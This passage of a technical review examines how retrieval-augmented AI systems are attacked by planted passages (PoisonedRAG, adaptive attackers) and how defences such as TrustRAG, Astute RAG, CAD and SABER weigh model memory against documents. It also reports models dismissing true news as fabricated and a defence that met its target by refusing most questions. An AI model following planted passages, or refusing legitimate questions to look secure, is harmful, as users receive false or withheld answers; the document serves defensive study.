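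An attacker who knew ShieldRAG's word-overlap filter did somewhat better than one who didn't. When the attacker could adjust the passages for up to ten rounds per question on HotpotQA, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 27% and accuracy fell from 56% to 51%. Wei and colleagues didn't test an attacker who could adjust passages based on the system's final answers.

### Tests by other researchers

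The designers of a defence choose its test conditions, so results from other groups are valuable. Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks against seven defences in their benchmark, RAG Security Bench. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce a particular false answer. The other six are meant to make the system refuse either chosen questions or any question that contains a chosen phrase.

On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, no attack against TrustRAG succeeded more than 6% of the time. Against Astute RAG, attacks aiming for a false answer succeeded between 33% and 69% of the time, but those aiming for a refusal succeeded at most 8% of the time. This difference makes sense because a planted passage that encourages refusal offers no answer to compete with the one in the memory passage.

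Astute RAG's results also depend heavily on the model. In tests on Natural Questions with five planted PoisonedRAG passages, Zhou and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 24% with GPT-4o, Si and colleagues 14% and Wei and colleagues 31%. Zhang and colleagues measured 58% with the weaker GPT-4o-mini. The set-ups differ in other ways, but a method that relies on the model's judgement would be expected to vary with the model.

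The accuracy figures in RAG Security Bench are less favourable to TrustRAG. Its accuracy was between 68% and 72% against the seven attacks aiming for a false answer. Another attack, Phantom, failed completely even without a defence. The undefended system answered 99% of the questions in that test correctly, compared with 95% for Astute RAG and 82% for TrustRAG. TrustRAG therefore lowered accuracy by 17 points when the attack had no effect, whereas Zhou and colleagues found an improvement on clean collections. The filter may have removed true passages, the second stage may have overruled them, or both, but the overall score doesn't show which.

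Zhang and colleagues also found strong resistance to planted documents in systems that decide whether to retrieve at all, such as FLARE. If the model can answer without documents, the system skips the search, so the planted text never reaches the model. This approach also relies on the model's memory, but before retrieval, and it too requires the model to judge correctly whether it can answer.

In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) audited the filters these defences use to remove passages before the model answers. They didn't test the comparison with memory.

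In a review of 21 published evaluations of defences, 12 gave no false-positive rate (the share of true passages a filter wrongly removes) for the setting the defence uses. A filter that deletes nearly everything would catch nearly every planted passage, so a high detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

They then ran their own version of TrustRAG's similarity filter on four collections. It wrongly removed 1% of true passages in a medical collection, about 15% in both a general and a legal one, and 67% in a financial one. The test was small, with 40 questions per collection, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise. The filter may remove the most true passages from financial documents because they repeat the same phrases and layouts.

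The filter's success also depended on how researchers had built the test passages. On the medical collection, it initially caught every planted passage, but it missed 83% of them when Kumar and Sahaym changed the passages' length without changing the false claim. A near-perfect result may reflect a quirk of the test material that a real attacker wouldn't reproduce.

They also ran TrustRAG's released filter on the original PoisonedRAG passages for 100 Natural Questions items, using the version of the passages that the retriever finds easily. The filter removed 99% of the planted passages, but it left no passages for 84 of the questions, so any correct answer to those would have to come from the model's memory. That works for old trivia, but in a financial archive the same filter might delete most of the true passages about a question whose answer the model never learned.

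### Benchmarks that barely need documents

The warning in *Architecture Matters* about testing Astute RAG on public questions applies to nearly all the results above. Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO all appeared before 2020, so current models may well have learned the answers.

The table gives accuracy figures from Wei and colleagues for 100 questions from each benchmark. The last two columns give accuracy when the attacker used PoisonedRAG to plant passages.

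| Model | Benchmark | No documents | Plain RAG, no attack | TrustRAG, attacked | ShieldRAG, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Natural Questions | 90% | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | HotpotQA | 82% | 81% | 75% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | MS-MARCO | 94% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 81% | 79% | 81% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HotpotQA | 56% | 55% | 56% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MS-MARCO | 82% | 89% | 88% | 91% |

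In five of the six rows, plain RAG with a clean collection did slightly worse than the model with no documents. The simplest defence on these questions would be to switch retrieval off. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, that would give 90% accuracy and leave the attacker no way to influence the answer. TrustRAG scored 91% and ShieldRAG 93%, which is one and three more questions correct.

A test like this can't distinguish a defence that weighs evidence well from one that ignores any document that contradicts the model's memory. Both would score highly, but the second would be useless for the questions people install RAG systems to answer, such as those about recent events or internal files.

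The results depend on the sample and the scoring. Zhou and colleagues found a much larger benefit from documents on HotpotQA, so their results there are a better test of how well TrustRAG preserves useful passages. TrustRAG scored 74% with no attack and 66% with one planted passage, both well above the closed-book score of 38%. With only one planted passage, most of the retrieved text is still genuine, and the system evidently used it.

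A better evaluation would report results separately for questions the model answers correctly without documents and questions it doesn't. In the first group, a defence only has to stop planted text from displacing a known answer, while in the second it has to find the true passage without help from memory, or at least avoid giving the false answer. The main results for TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG and ShieldRAG combine the two groups, and on benchmarks this familiar, the average mostly reflects the first.

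## How much weight the model's memory should get

Astute RAG, TrustRAG and ShieldRAG all leave the final decision to the model, which reads a passage it wrote from memory alongside evidence from the documents and picks an answer. Judging how well models do this (premise 4) requires a standard for comparison. The rule below, a simple application of Bayes' theorem, can serve as one, though it isn't an established result about RAG systems.

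### A rule for weighing memory against documents

Suppose the model's memory gives one answer and k documents all give another. Let m be the chance that memory is right on a question of this kind, and d the chance that any one document is right. Assume that exactly one side is right, and that each source is right or wrong independently of the others. Memory is right and all the documents are wrong with probability m(1 − d)ᵏ. The reverse has probability (1 − m)dᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds in favour of memory:

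odds = [m / (1 − m)] · [(1 − d) / d]ᵏ

| Memory right (m) | Each document right (d) | Documents (k) | Odds for memory | Chance that memory is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 3.86 | 79% |
| 0.25 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.14 | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.47 | 32% |

With a single document, the rule is to follow the more reliable source, so a resolver should keep the model's answer when m is greater than d. Wang, Wan and colleagues found a near-even split in ordinary search (47.4% to 52.6%), which is roughly what the rule predicts when memory and search results are about equally reliable.

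The more documents contradict the model's memory, the more accurate memory has to be to outweigh them. If each document is right 70% of the time, memory has to be right about 93% of the time to outweigh three of them and nearly 99% to outweigh five. But a document that is right only half the time multiplies the odds by 1, so adding more like it doesn't change the accuracy required.

The value of m has to depend on the question, because a model's average accuracy would be too low for questions about famous companies and too high for questions about obscure films.

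### Three documents or one?

The third row of the table favours the documents only because the three are independent. If one author wrote all three, they are right or wrong together and count as one document. The chance that memory is right then rises from 41% back to 79%.

Even a little doubt about the documents' independence matters. Suppose the three documents are probably independent, but there is about a 5% chance that they share one author who is right 70% of the time. The model's answer and the documents' answer are then about equally likely to be correct. If the possible shared author is an attacker whose documents are always false, a chance of about 1% has the same effect. This is a good argument for giving the model's memory some weight even when several documents contradict it.

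The formula also underrates documents because it assumes the question has only two possible answers. Independent authors who make mistakes will usually make different ones, so they are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. When three independent documents agree, allowing for ten equally likely wrong answers lowers the odds for memory from 0.71 to 0.007. Agreement between sources that really are independent is therefore very strong evidence, which an attacker can fake by planting several matching passages.

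So a resolver should count sources rather than passages. TrustRAG's similarity filter could help, because near-copies probably share an origin, but it deletes the cluster instead of counting it as one document. If five news reports come from one press release and the resolver counts them as one source that is right 95% of the time, memory has a 32% chance of being right, as in the last row of the table, and the resolver accepts the reports. The resolver still needs some way to determine that a press release is more reliable than an anonymous web page, which the text alone may not show.

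### What models do

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested how much models' choices depend on their confidence in memory and on the document's plausibility. They wrote 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, sports records and recent news, and gave the model one document for each. They then changed the answer in each document by varying amounts, for example by multiplying true numerical values by factors from 0.1 to 10.

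When a model's memory was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 61% of the time and its own 33% of the time. Claude Opus did much better, giving the document's answer 31% of the time and its own 59% of the time. When only the document was right, both models followed it 90% of the time.

Models followed the document less often when they assigned a higher probability to their own answer, which is the direction the rule requires, but the effect was small. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the share of cases in which the model followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. For a single document with 70% accuracy, the rule lowers the probability that the document is right by about 9 points for every 10-point rise in m.

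A weak response is partly justified, because a model's probability for its own answer is a poor estimate of m. Llama-3 assigned its answers an average probability of 73%, but only 23% of them were right. With d at 0.7, the formula gives memory a 54% chance of being right if m is set to 0.73, but only 11% if m is set to the true figure of 0.23. A resolver that used the model's raw probability would keep the wrong answer in most of these conflicts.

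Models were also less likely to follow the document when its value was implausible, which fits the rule if an absurd claim lowers d. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted the correct 30 mg from the original document and a false 45 mg from an altered one, but it rejected 300 mg. This protection doesn't help against plausible false answers, and it is unreliable against implausible ones, since GPT-4o also accepted a speed-skating record ten times too long.

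Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, studied how models respond to different numbers of passages for and against their memory. Earlier researchers had made false documents by swapping one name for another, and models often ignored them, perhaps because the rest of the text still pointed to the true answer. Xie and colleagues instead had ChatGPT write coherent false passages, which models readily accepted when given no other evidence. They then mixed these passages with others that supported the model's memory. The table shows the share of answers to PopQA questions that followed memory, excluding answers that followed neither side.

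| Passages for memory | Passages against | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4% | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 65% |
| 2 | 2 | 63% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 86% | 91% |

Adding one passage in support of memory raised GPT-4's figure from 9% to 50% against the same two opposing passages. If the model wrote that passage from its own memory, it contains no new evidence and should get no weight under the rule. The increase helps explain why Astute RAG and TrustRAG write the memory down. Doing so corrects the model's tendency to neglect what it knows once it has documents to read.

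The models also followed the side with more passages, although many of the passages were generated by the same process and were hardly independent. Some models were also sensitive to the order of the passages, which the rule does not include. PaLM 2 followed its memory 39% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 72% of the time when the opposing passage came first. GPT-4's figures were almost the same in either order.

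These are old models, but newer ones don't seem to follow the rule more closely. In Jeripity Venkata's 2026 test, four of the five models followed a single false sentence on 97% to 100% of the least popular subjects and on 94% to 99% of the most popular, so they gave almost no extra weight to the facts they were most likely to know. If memory is right 90% of the time, following a single contradicting sentence makes sense only when such sentences are right more than 90% of the time.

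After a model had answered, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's page views cut the odds of switching to the false answer by 31% to 40%. Llama 4 Maverick switched on 85% of the least popular subjects, but still switched on 54% of the most popular.

### Changing the probability of each word

Some methods use a formula to balance the model's memory against the documents, instead of leaving that balance to the model. They run the model twice for each token it generates, once without the documents and once with them, and combine the resulting probabilities, p₀(y) and p_c(y), for each possible token y.

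The best-known method of this kind is context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, designed for models that cling to outdated memory. In their example, a document says that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the model still answers that it has won twice. CAD boosts the tokens that became more likely when the model read the document:

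p_CAD(y) ∝ p_c(y) · [p_c(y) / p₀(y)]^α

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α moves the output further from the model's memory. Shi and colleagues set α to 1 for questions where documents and memory conflict.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, found that a fixed α does damage when there is no conflict to correct. On TriviaQA, CAD lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 86% to 40%. Their version recalculates α for each token t from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

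α_t = JSD(p₀ ‖ p_c)

AdaCAD scored 82.5% on the same test. It shifts the model's output towards the document, only slightly when the document agrees with the model's memory and more strongly the more they disagree. A memory check needs to shift the output towards the model's memory instead.

Both papers report success on NQ-Swap, a set of questions for which researchers replaced the true answer in a document with a random name or other entity of the same kind. The score is the share of questions on which the model gives the replacement. For a system that faces injected passages, that score is close to an attack success rate:

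| Model | Ordinary decoding | AdaCAD | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 55% | 68% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48% | 62% | 78% |
| Llama-3-70B | 56% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 67% | 67% |

On Llama-3-8B, CAD raised the share of false answers by 30 points. The figures make it fairly clear that decoding built to favour documents would amplify the effect of an injected passage. They don't directly measure a poisoning attack, though, because nobody planted these documents in a collection and the models may not have known every true answer.

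Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, explain why with one formula that covers all these methods:

q(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 − τ) · p_c(y)^τ

Setting τ to 0 gives memory alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary decoding with the document. Values between 0 and 1 blend the two. CAD uses τ = 1 + α, which gives memory a negative exponent, so the method penalises an answer for being one the model already believed. If a is the right token and b the wrong one, the log-odds between them change in a straight line as τ rises:

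log[q(a)/q(b)] = (1 − τ) · log[p₀(a)/p₀(b)] + τ · log[p_c(a)/p_c(b)]

When memory correctly favours a and the document favours b, any τ above 1 makes the error worse than it would be under ordinary decoding, with no limit on how much worse. The same setting helps when memory is wrong and the document is right. No fixed τ suits both cases, so the system needs a way to determine which case applies.

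Jiang and colleagues' own method compares the model's confidence with and without the document. If the top token has a higher probability with the document, the method pushes towards the document. Otherwise, it blends the predictions made with and without it. They tested the method on facts that each model had answered correctly under three wordings of the question, paired with a false document. It raised the share of correct answers from below 6% to between 16% and 33% across four families of models, so the false document still led the models to wrong answers at least two-thirds of the time. A persuasive false passage can raise the model's confidence as easily as a true one, and the method then pushes towards the false answer.

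### A dial that can turn towards memory

CK-PLUG, the method in *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), can give memory extra weight as well as less. Like TruthfulRAG, it takes a rise in entropy as the sign of a conflict. By default it intervenes on any token where the document raises the entropy at all, and scores each candidate as follows:

score(y) = α · log p₀(y) + (1 − α) · log[p_c(y) / p₀(y)]

Here a higher α gives more weight to memory, the reverse of its meaning in CAD. At α = 1 only memory counts, and at α = 0 only the change caused by the document does. At α = 0.5 the terms in p₀ cancel, so the candidates keep the same order as in ordinary decoding. This is consistent with the experiments, where that setting gave results close to the baseline.

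CK-PLUG can also set α automatically from the entropies with and without the document:

α = H(p_c) / [H(p₀) + H(p_c)]

The method acts only when the document has raised the entropy, so this α is always above 0.5. The automatic version therefore shifts the answer only towards memory, which makes it more suitable for the defence than CAD or AdaCAD.

The question about OpenAI shows how the methods differ. Suppose the answer is a single token, either Altman or Cook, and without documents the model gives Altman 90% and Cook 10%. An injected passage names Cook. The table gives Altman's probability for three degrees of influence by the passage, with CAD's α set to 1 and CK-PLUG in automatic mode.

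| Method | Weak influence | Moderate influence | Strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 60% | 40% | 2% |
| CAD | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| AdaCAD | 56% | 28% | 0% |
| CK-PLUG | 71% | 65% | 2% |

In the first column, ordinary decoding would still answer Altman, but CAD changes that to a confident answer of Cook. CK-PLUG restores the right answer in the second column. In the third, CK-PLUG has no effect because the passage has made the model more certain. TruthfulRAG's test fails in the same situation.

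On Natural Questions with falsified documents, turning CK-PLUG's dial from 0 to 1 raised the share of Llama-3-8B's answers that matched its memory from 7% to 58%, compared with 34% in ordinary decoding. But even at 1, the model gave the document's false answer 22.5% of the time, probably in part because CK-PLUG doesn't adjust tokens on which the document raised the model's confidence. Removing the conflict test so that CK-PLUG adjusts every token isn't a good solution, because it lowered the share of responses that contained either the true answer or the document's from 87% to 73%.

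With ordinary retrieval, the automatic version made little difference. Llama-3-8B's score rose from 45.2% to 46.5% on Natural Questions and from 43.1% to 46.7% on HotpotQA, and fell slightly on a fact-checking benchmark.

*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) reports that methods that blend decoding with and without the document benefit mostly from choosing between the two, and that mixing them is rarely needed. A resolver could therefore generate one answer with the document and one without it, then pick one.

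### Choosing between two finished answers

The simplest way to choose between the model's answer with the document and its answer without it is to compare the model's confidence in each. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average token probability and kept the answer that scored higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on their benchmark from 61.5% to 69.3%. Answers given with a document tend to have much higher probabilities whether or not they are right, so the researchers then compared each score's percentile among answers of the same type. Accuracy rose to 75.4%. Their measure of wrongly following the document fell from 0.304 to 0.107, while their measure of wrongly keeping memory rose from 0.021 to 0.085.

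Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal "situated faithfulness", meaning that a model answers correctly whether the document is right or wrong. They asked each question twice, once with a true document and once with a false one, and averaged the two accuracies. With false documents, a model can do no better than its closed-book accuracy (its accuracy without any document), so the highest possible average is halfway between that accuracy and 100%.

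They compared a rule-based approach with a self-guided one. In the rule-based approach, the system extracts a confidence score and a fixed rule picks the answer. The best rule kept the model's own answer if that answer's probability exceeded a threshold, 0.5 by default. In the self-guided approach, the prompt includes a warning that the document may be wrong, and the model chooses the answer, in some versions after writing out its reasoning. The table gives average scores over six sets of questions.

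| Model | Ordinary prompt | Threshold on memory | Best self-guided method, prompting only | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 78% | 85% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 67% | 69.5% | 79.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 51% | 59% | 56% | 74% |

The stronger models did better when they reasoned about the conflict, but the small model did better with a fixed rule. In one failure, Llama-3-8B correctly recalled that Richard J. Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976, then accepted a false document's claim that he had governed Philadelphia for 21 years. Training the model on pairs of good and bad reasoning raised its overall score to 62%.

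A threshold on memory works well when the model's memory is good. With GPT-4o on TriviaQA, it raised accuracy with false documents from 23% to 88% and lowered accuracy with true ones by only 3 points. But on questions drawn from ClashEval, where GPT-4o knew only 39% of the answers, it lowered accuracy with true documents from 85% to 62%, and the overall score was lower than with an ordinary prompt.

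The default threshold also suits the test better than it would suit most real collections. Half of the documents in the test were false, so d was 0.5, and under the rule for a single document, the system should keep memory when m is above 0.5. If 95% of the documents in a company's archive are accurate, the threshold should be 0.95. A designer who copied the default would reject many true documents.

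Good calibration doesn't guarantee good choices either. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence score can't separate the answers it knows from the ones it doesn't. In their tests with Llama-3-8B, recalibrating the scores raised the average result only from 60.6% to 60.8%.

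They also found that confidence in memory was a better guide than confidence in the document. GPT-4o scored 74% when the threshold was applied to memory and 62% when it was applied to the document's answer. Models estimate m badly and d even worse, so a designer probably has to get d from outside the model, for instance by checking a sample of the collection by hand.

### Which methods need word probabilities

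Many commercial models don't reveal the probabilities behind their words, or reveal only a few of them, and this rules out some methods.

| Method | What the system needs from the model |
|---|---|
| CAD, AdaCAD, CK-PLUG, Jiang and colleagues' method | Probabilities for all candidate tokens at every step, with and without documents |
| Wu and colleagues' comparison of answers | Probabilities of the tokens in each finished answer |
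| Threshold on memory | Probabilities of the tokens in the internal answer, or repeated samples |
| Self-guided reasoning by prompting | Text only |
| Self-guided reasoning with extra training | Access to train the model |

The methods in the first row need a model that the designer runs directly. Wu and colleagues could apply their comparison to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, but not to the Claude and Gemini models they tested. If a model returns only text, the threshold can use agreement across repeated samples instead. When Huang and colleagues tuned this threshold on other questions from the same benchmarks, Llama-3-8B scored 60.7%, about the same as with token probabilities (60.6%). Without tuning, it scored 55.7%. Repeated sampling also needs several extra calls for every question.

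## False alarms: changed facts, private facts and wrong memories

The more weight a resolver gives to memory, the more often it will overrule true documents. Under premise 5, this is rare because disagreement usually comes from a false passage, but that assumption is probably wrong for most collections.

### Four causes of conflict with a true document

Some facts change after a model's training ends. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, *Wired* asked several AI systems about it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen". According to Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the reply listed "social media misinformation" as a possible source of confusion. A resolver that favoured the model's memory would have rejected every accurate report of the capture.

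In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 rejected true documents when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025 while its search tool was switched off. Storyboard18 reports that the model dismissed news articles, images and screenshots as fabricated. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ended in 2024, and it accepted the date once it could search.

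A model can't have learned a company's private rules, but it may guess them. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from 30 days to 60. If the model guesses 30 because that is a common period, a resolver that favours the model's memory will reject the current policy and may keep the old one, which happens to match the guess.

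A model's memory can also contain a popular misconception. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a fact-checking benchmark, Llama-3.1-70B accepted claims about diatomaceous earth, a powder some people take to "detox". The model recognised that scientific evidence for the detox benefits is lacking but still relied on the powder's reputation as an aid to mineral absorption, so faulty reasoning also played a part. A resolver that trusted the model's answer would reject an accurate medical page.

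Finally, the model's answer and the document may reflect different readings of the question. One example, from Hu, Singh and colleagues' *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), is the question of who has won the most Album of the Year awards. Taylor Swift has won the most among artists, but studio engineers also receive the award, and some have won it at least four times. If the model answers "Taylor Swift", a resolver that favours the model's memory will reject a page that correctly names an engineer.

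The resolver makes the same mistake in all four cases, but the cases need different remedies. A date might have helped with the Maduro question, and an option to decline would help with the company policy. Neither would help much with a misconception in which the model has high confidence. For the awards, the system needs to ask which record the user means.

### How often a conflict means an attack

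An example with invented numbers shows why false alarms can outnumber attacks. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions from a collection that is accurate apart from a few injected passages:

| Situation | Questions |
|---|---|
| An injected passage gives a false answer, and memory is right | 10 |
| The fact has changed since training | 50 |
| Memory is wrong for another reason | 94 |
| Memory and documents agree | 846 |

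If the system detects every conflict, it finds 154, and only 10 of them (6.5%) involve an injection, even though the model's memory is right on 90% of the 940 questions that involve neither an attack nor a changed fact.

A resolver that always followed the documents would answer 990 questions correctly, and one that always followed memory would answer 856 correctly. A resolver that caught all ten injections would do better than one that always followed the documents only if it rejected the true document in fewer than ten of the other 144 conflicts. An attacker's answer may do more harm than an outdated one, which would justify some false alarms. But always following memory would do less harm than always following the documents only if an attacker's answer did more than 14 times as much harm as an outdated one.

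Poisoning benchmarks can't reveal this problem because they usually inject a passage for every question. For instance, in *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) attack all 100 questions they test from each of two benchmarks. Every conflict then involves an injected passage, so a resolver that always distrusted the documents would appear to work very well.

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can remove far more true passages than false ones. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that its filter, which doesn't use the model's memory, typically removes less than 6% of clean texts. With five passages for each of the 1,000 questions and ten injected passages in total, a 6% rate would remove about 300 true passages to catch at most ten false ones. Most of these removals wouldn't change the answer, since other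 passages would remain. A filter that looks for contradictions between documents did worse in Kumar and Sahaym's tests, removing 42% of true passages. Over half of the evaluations they reviewed gave no false-positive rate.

### Experiments with changed facts

Hu and colleagues collected 144 questions about facts that typically change over days or weeks, and tested 13 models with and without web search. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with search. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 34.0% to 64.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 26.4% to 49.3%. A resolver that always kept the model's own answer would lose 21 to 31 points of accuracy on such questions with these three models.

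The benchmarks also went out of date. Hu and colleagues checked the reference answers and found that 76% of the errors arose because the true answer had changed.

Even with search, the models got many questions wrong, mostly because conflicting pages misled them after they had found the right one. Hu and colleagues tested this with fixed sets of documents, varying the misleading pages. GPT-5.4-mini scored 70.8% with only the correct evidence and 64.6% when they added outdated pages. Its score fell to 55.6% when the added pages also included ones that answered a slightly different question, and to 43.1% when they included fabricated claims and old claims with new dates. Checking pages against the model's memory would be a poor remedy for the outdated ones, because a stale memory would probably match them.

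*Facts Fade Fast* (2025) found outdated medical knowledge in all eight models it tested. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues collected 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. They gave 14 models the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline, then scored whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every part of the revision.

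| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

Outdated advice accounted for a minority of the failures. Only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers retained it, while many left out a condition or included only part of the change. Prompting the model to prioritize the revised evidence lowered that share to 4.3% and raised clinical correctness by 2.4 points, but it didn't significantly increase the share of complete answers. Because the old recommendation was in the prompt, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's memory.

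*Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) also found that models almost universally follow up-to-date evidence. This suggests that a plain RAG system seldom rejects an update, and that most false alarms from a memory check would be errors the system wouldn't make without the check.

The same study also found the reverse problem, in which outdated documents can overturn answers that the model already has right. A check that favours the model's memory would help when that memory is newer than the collection. Such a check may therefore benefit an archive that nobody has cleaned up for years, although it would harm a news service.

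### The cost on clean documents

Earlier tests disagree about whether TrustRAG raises or lowers accuracy on clean documents. Dahal and Xiong tried their own adaptation of TrustRAG on 200 clean questions from each of two benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini judging the answers:

| Benchmark | System | Right | Wrong | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No defence | 87 | 33 | 80 |
| HotpotQA | TrustRAG | 29 | 24 | 147 |
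| Natural Questions | No defence | 92 | 42 | 66 |
| Natural Questions | TrustRAG | 45 | 16 | 139 |

The judge couldn't classify about 70% of TrustRAG's answers, so Dahal and Xiong leave open whether the defence preserves accuracy. Among the questions answered correctly without a defence, the judge could classify 52 of TrustRAG's answers. Of these, 43 were still right and 9, about a sixth, were not, but these 52 answers may not be typical of the rest.

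False alarms tend to reduce accuracy more when the model knows less about the subject. In Huang and colleagues' test of a confidence threshold, GPT-4o lost little accuracy on familiar trivia when the documents were true, but a lot on questions it mostly couldn't answer from memory.

A memory check can also raise accuracy on clean collections, as ShieldRAG's memory passage did, because retrieved text can distract a model even when nobody has tampered with it. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) selected questions that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 could answer from memory, and found that they no longer answered all of them correctly when given retrieved text. A memory check can recover some of these answers, so it works best on questions about old, public facts, which are the kind most researchers have tested it on.

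### Using memory only when it is confident or current

A designer could let the model's memory overrule documents only when the model is confident. This should help most with private facts, where the model is guessing. In the invented example, suppose a confidence threshold removes 80 of the 94 ordinary memory errors but leaves the 50 changed facts, because the model is just as confident in outdated answers. The system then finds 74 conflicts, of which 10 (13.5%) involve an injection.

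For changed facts, the resolver could compare dates and stop the model's memory from overriding any document newer than its training data. If this removed 40 of the 50 changed facts and none of the injections, 10 of the remaining 34 conflicts (29%) would be attacks and the rest would still be false alarms. Assuming that it would remove no injections is far too generous, because a newly planted passage is also newer than the training data, so the rule would exempt it from the check.

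The rule would work better if it applied only to facts that can change. Being new doesn't make a page more reliable about who wrote an old novel, but a new page may well be more accurate than the model about who runs OpenAI. However, the system would lose most of its protection on questions about facts that can change.

The training cutoff is also hard to establish. Grok-4's self-reported cutoff is November 2023, but *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested its knowledge of events and estimated a cutoff in late 2024. A resolver that relied on the self-reported date would disregard the model's usable knowledge of about a year of events.

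The date of a claim isn't always the date of the fact it concerns. In *RealFactBench*, GPT-4o's fact-checking accuracy was 70% on claims from before 2024 but 49% on the newest ones. But in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025), GPT-4o did better on claims from after its cutoff (80%) than on earlier ones (73%). One possible reason is that people keep making new claims about old events, which the model may already know about.

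Some outdated answers would pass a date check because the change happened before training ended. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that have learned both the old and the new version of a fact but tend to answer with the old one. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that this kind of conflict can arise because training mixes texts from different periods without a way to tell them apart.

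In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, putting dates in the prompt changed little on its own, but large models responded almost perfectly to an explicit statement of when the evidence stopped applying. A company can often supply such statements because it knows when one policy replaced another. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that tracks how documents replace each other. VersionRAG scored 90% on questions about document versions, compared with 58% for plain RAG.

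### Showing the disagreement to the user

A system can also give the document's answer with a warning that other evidence conflicts with it. After a false alarm, the user still gets the correct answer but has to read an unnecessary warning. In the invented example, though, the system would show 154 warnings per 1,000 questions, and only about one in 15 would involve an attack. Users might soon ignore them.

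Zahweh and colleagues reduce this burden by checking new documents against existing ones when a user uploads them. Whoever uploads a revised policy probably knows which version is current and can resolve the conflict once, whereas an employee who asks about the policy months later may not know. The check compares documents with each other and doesn't use the model's memory.

Models aren't yet reliable at reporting conflicts in this setting. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) tested 13 models on company-style tasks, some of which included contradictory facts. The best, DeepSeek-R1, recognised the contradiction in only 44.3% of those cases. Instructions for handling conflicts improved the results, but models still often answered when the documents were insufficient, even though they had been told to refuse.

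### Declining to answer

If neither memory nor the documents seem reliable, the system can decline to answer. Refusing can also easily make a weak defence look strong. In *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a defence at the answer-writing stage met its target by refusing most questions, which lowered accuracy on clean documents by 58 to 74 points. None of the defences reviewed in the paper had a published refusal rate alongside its attack success rate.

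Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, designed a system that declines more selectively. Most resolvers choose between the model's memory and the document, which assumes that one of them is right. This system assesses each answer separately, which allows for both being wrong. Zhu and colleagues ran four small models on about 69,000 question-document pairs, many with deliberately false documents, and recorded whether each model was right from memory and whether it was right with the document. Llama-3.1-8B was wrong both times on 18% of the TriviaQA questions and 40% of the Natural Questions ones.

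Their system, SABER, learns to predict these outcomes from the model's internal values:

1. The model reads the question alone, and the system records its internal state as a sign of what it knows.
2. The model writes three lines of reasoning from memory and three from the document.
3. The model rereads each one and judges whether it is reliable. The system records the internal states during this step and averages them for each source.
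4. Two small classifiers use all these values to estimate the probability that the memory answer is right and the probability that the document answer is right.
5. If only one probability reaches a threshold, 0.5 by default, the system gives that answer. If both do, it gives the likelier one. If neither does, it declines, or gives the likelier answer anyway if the designer prefers.

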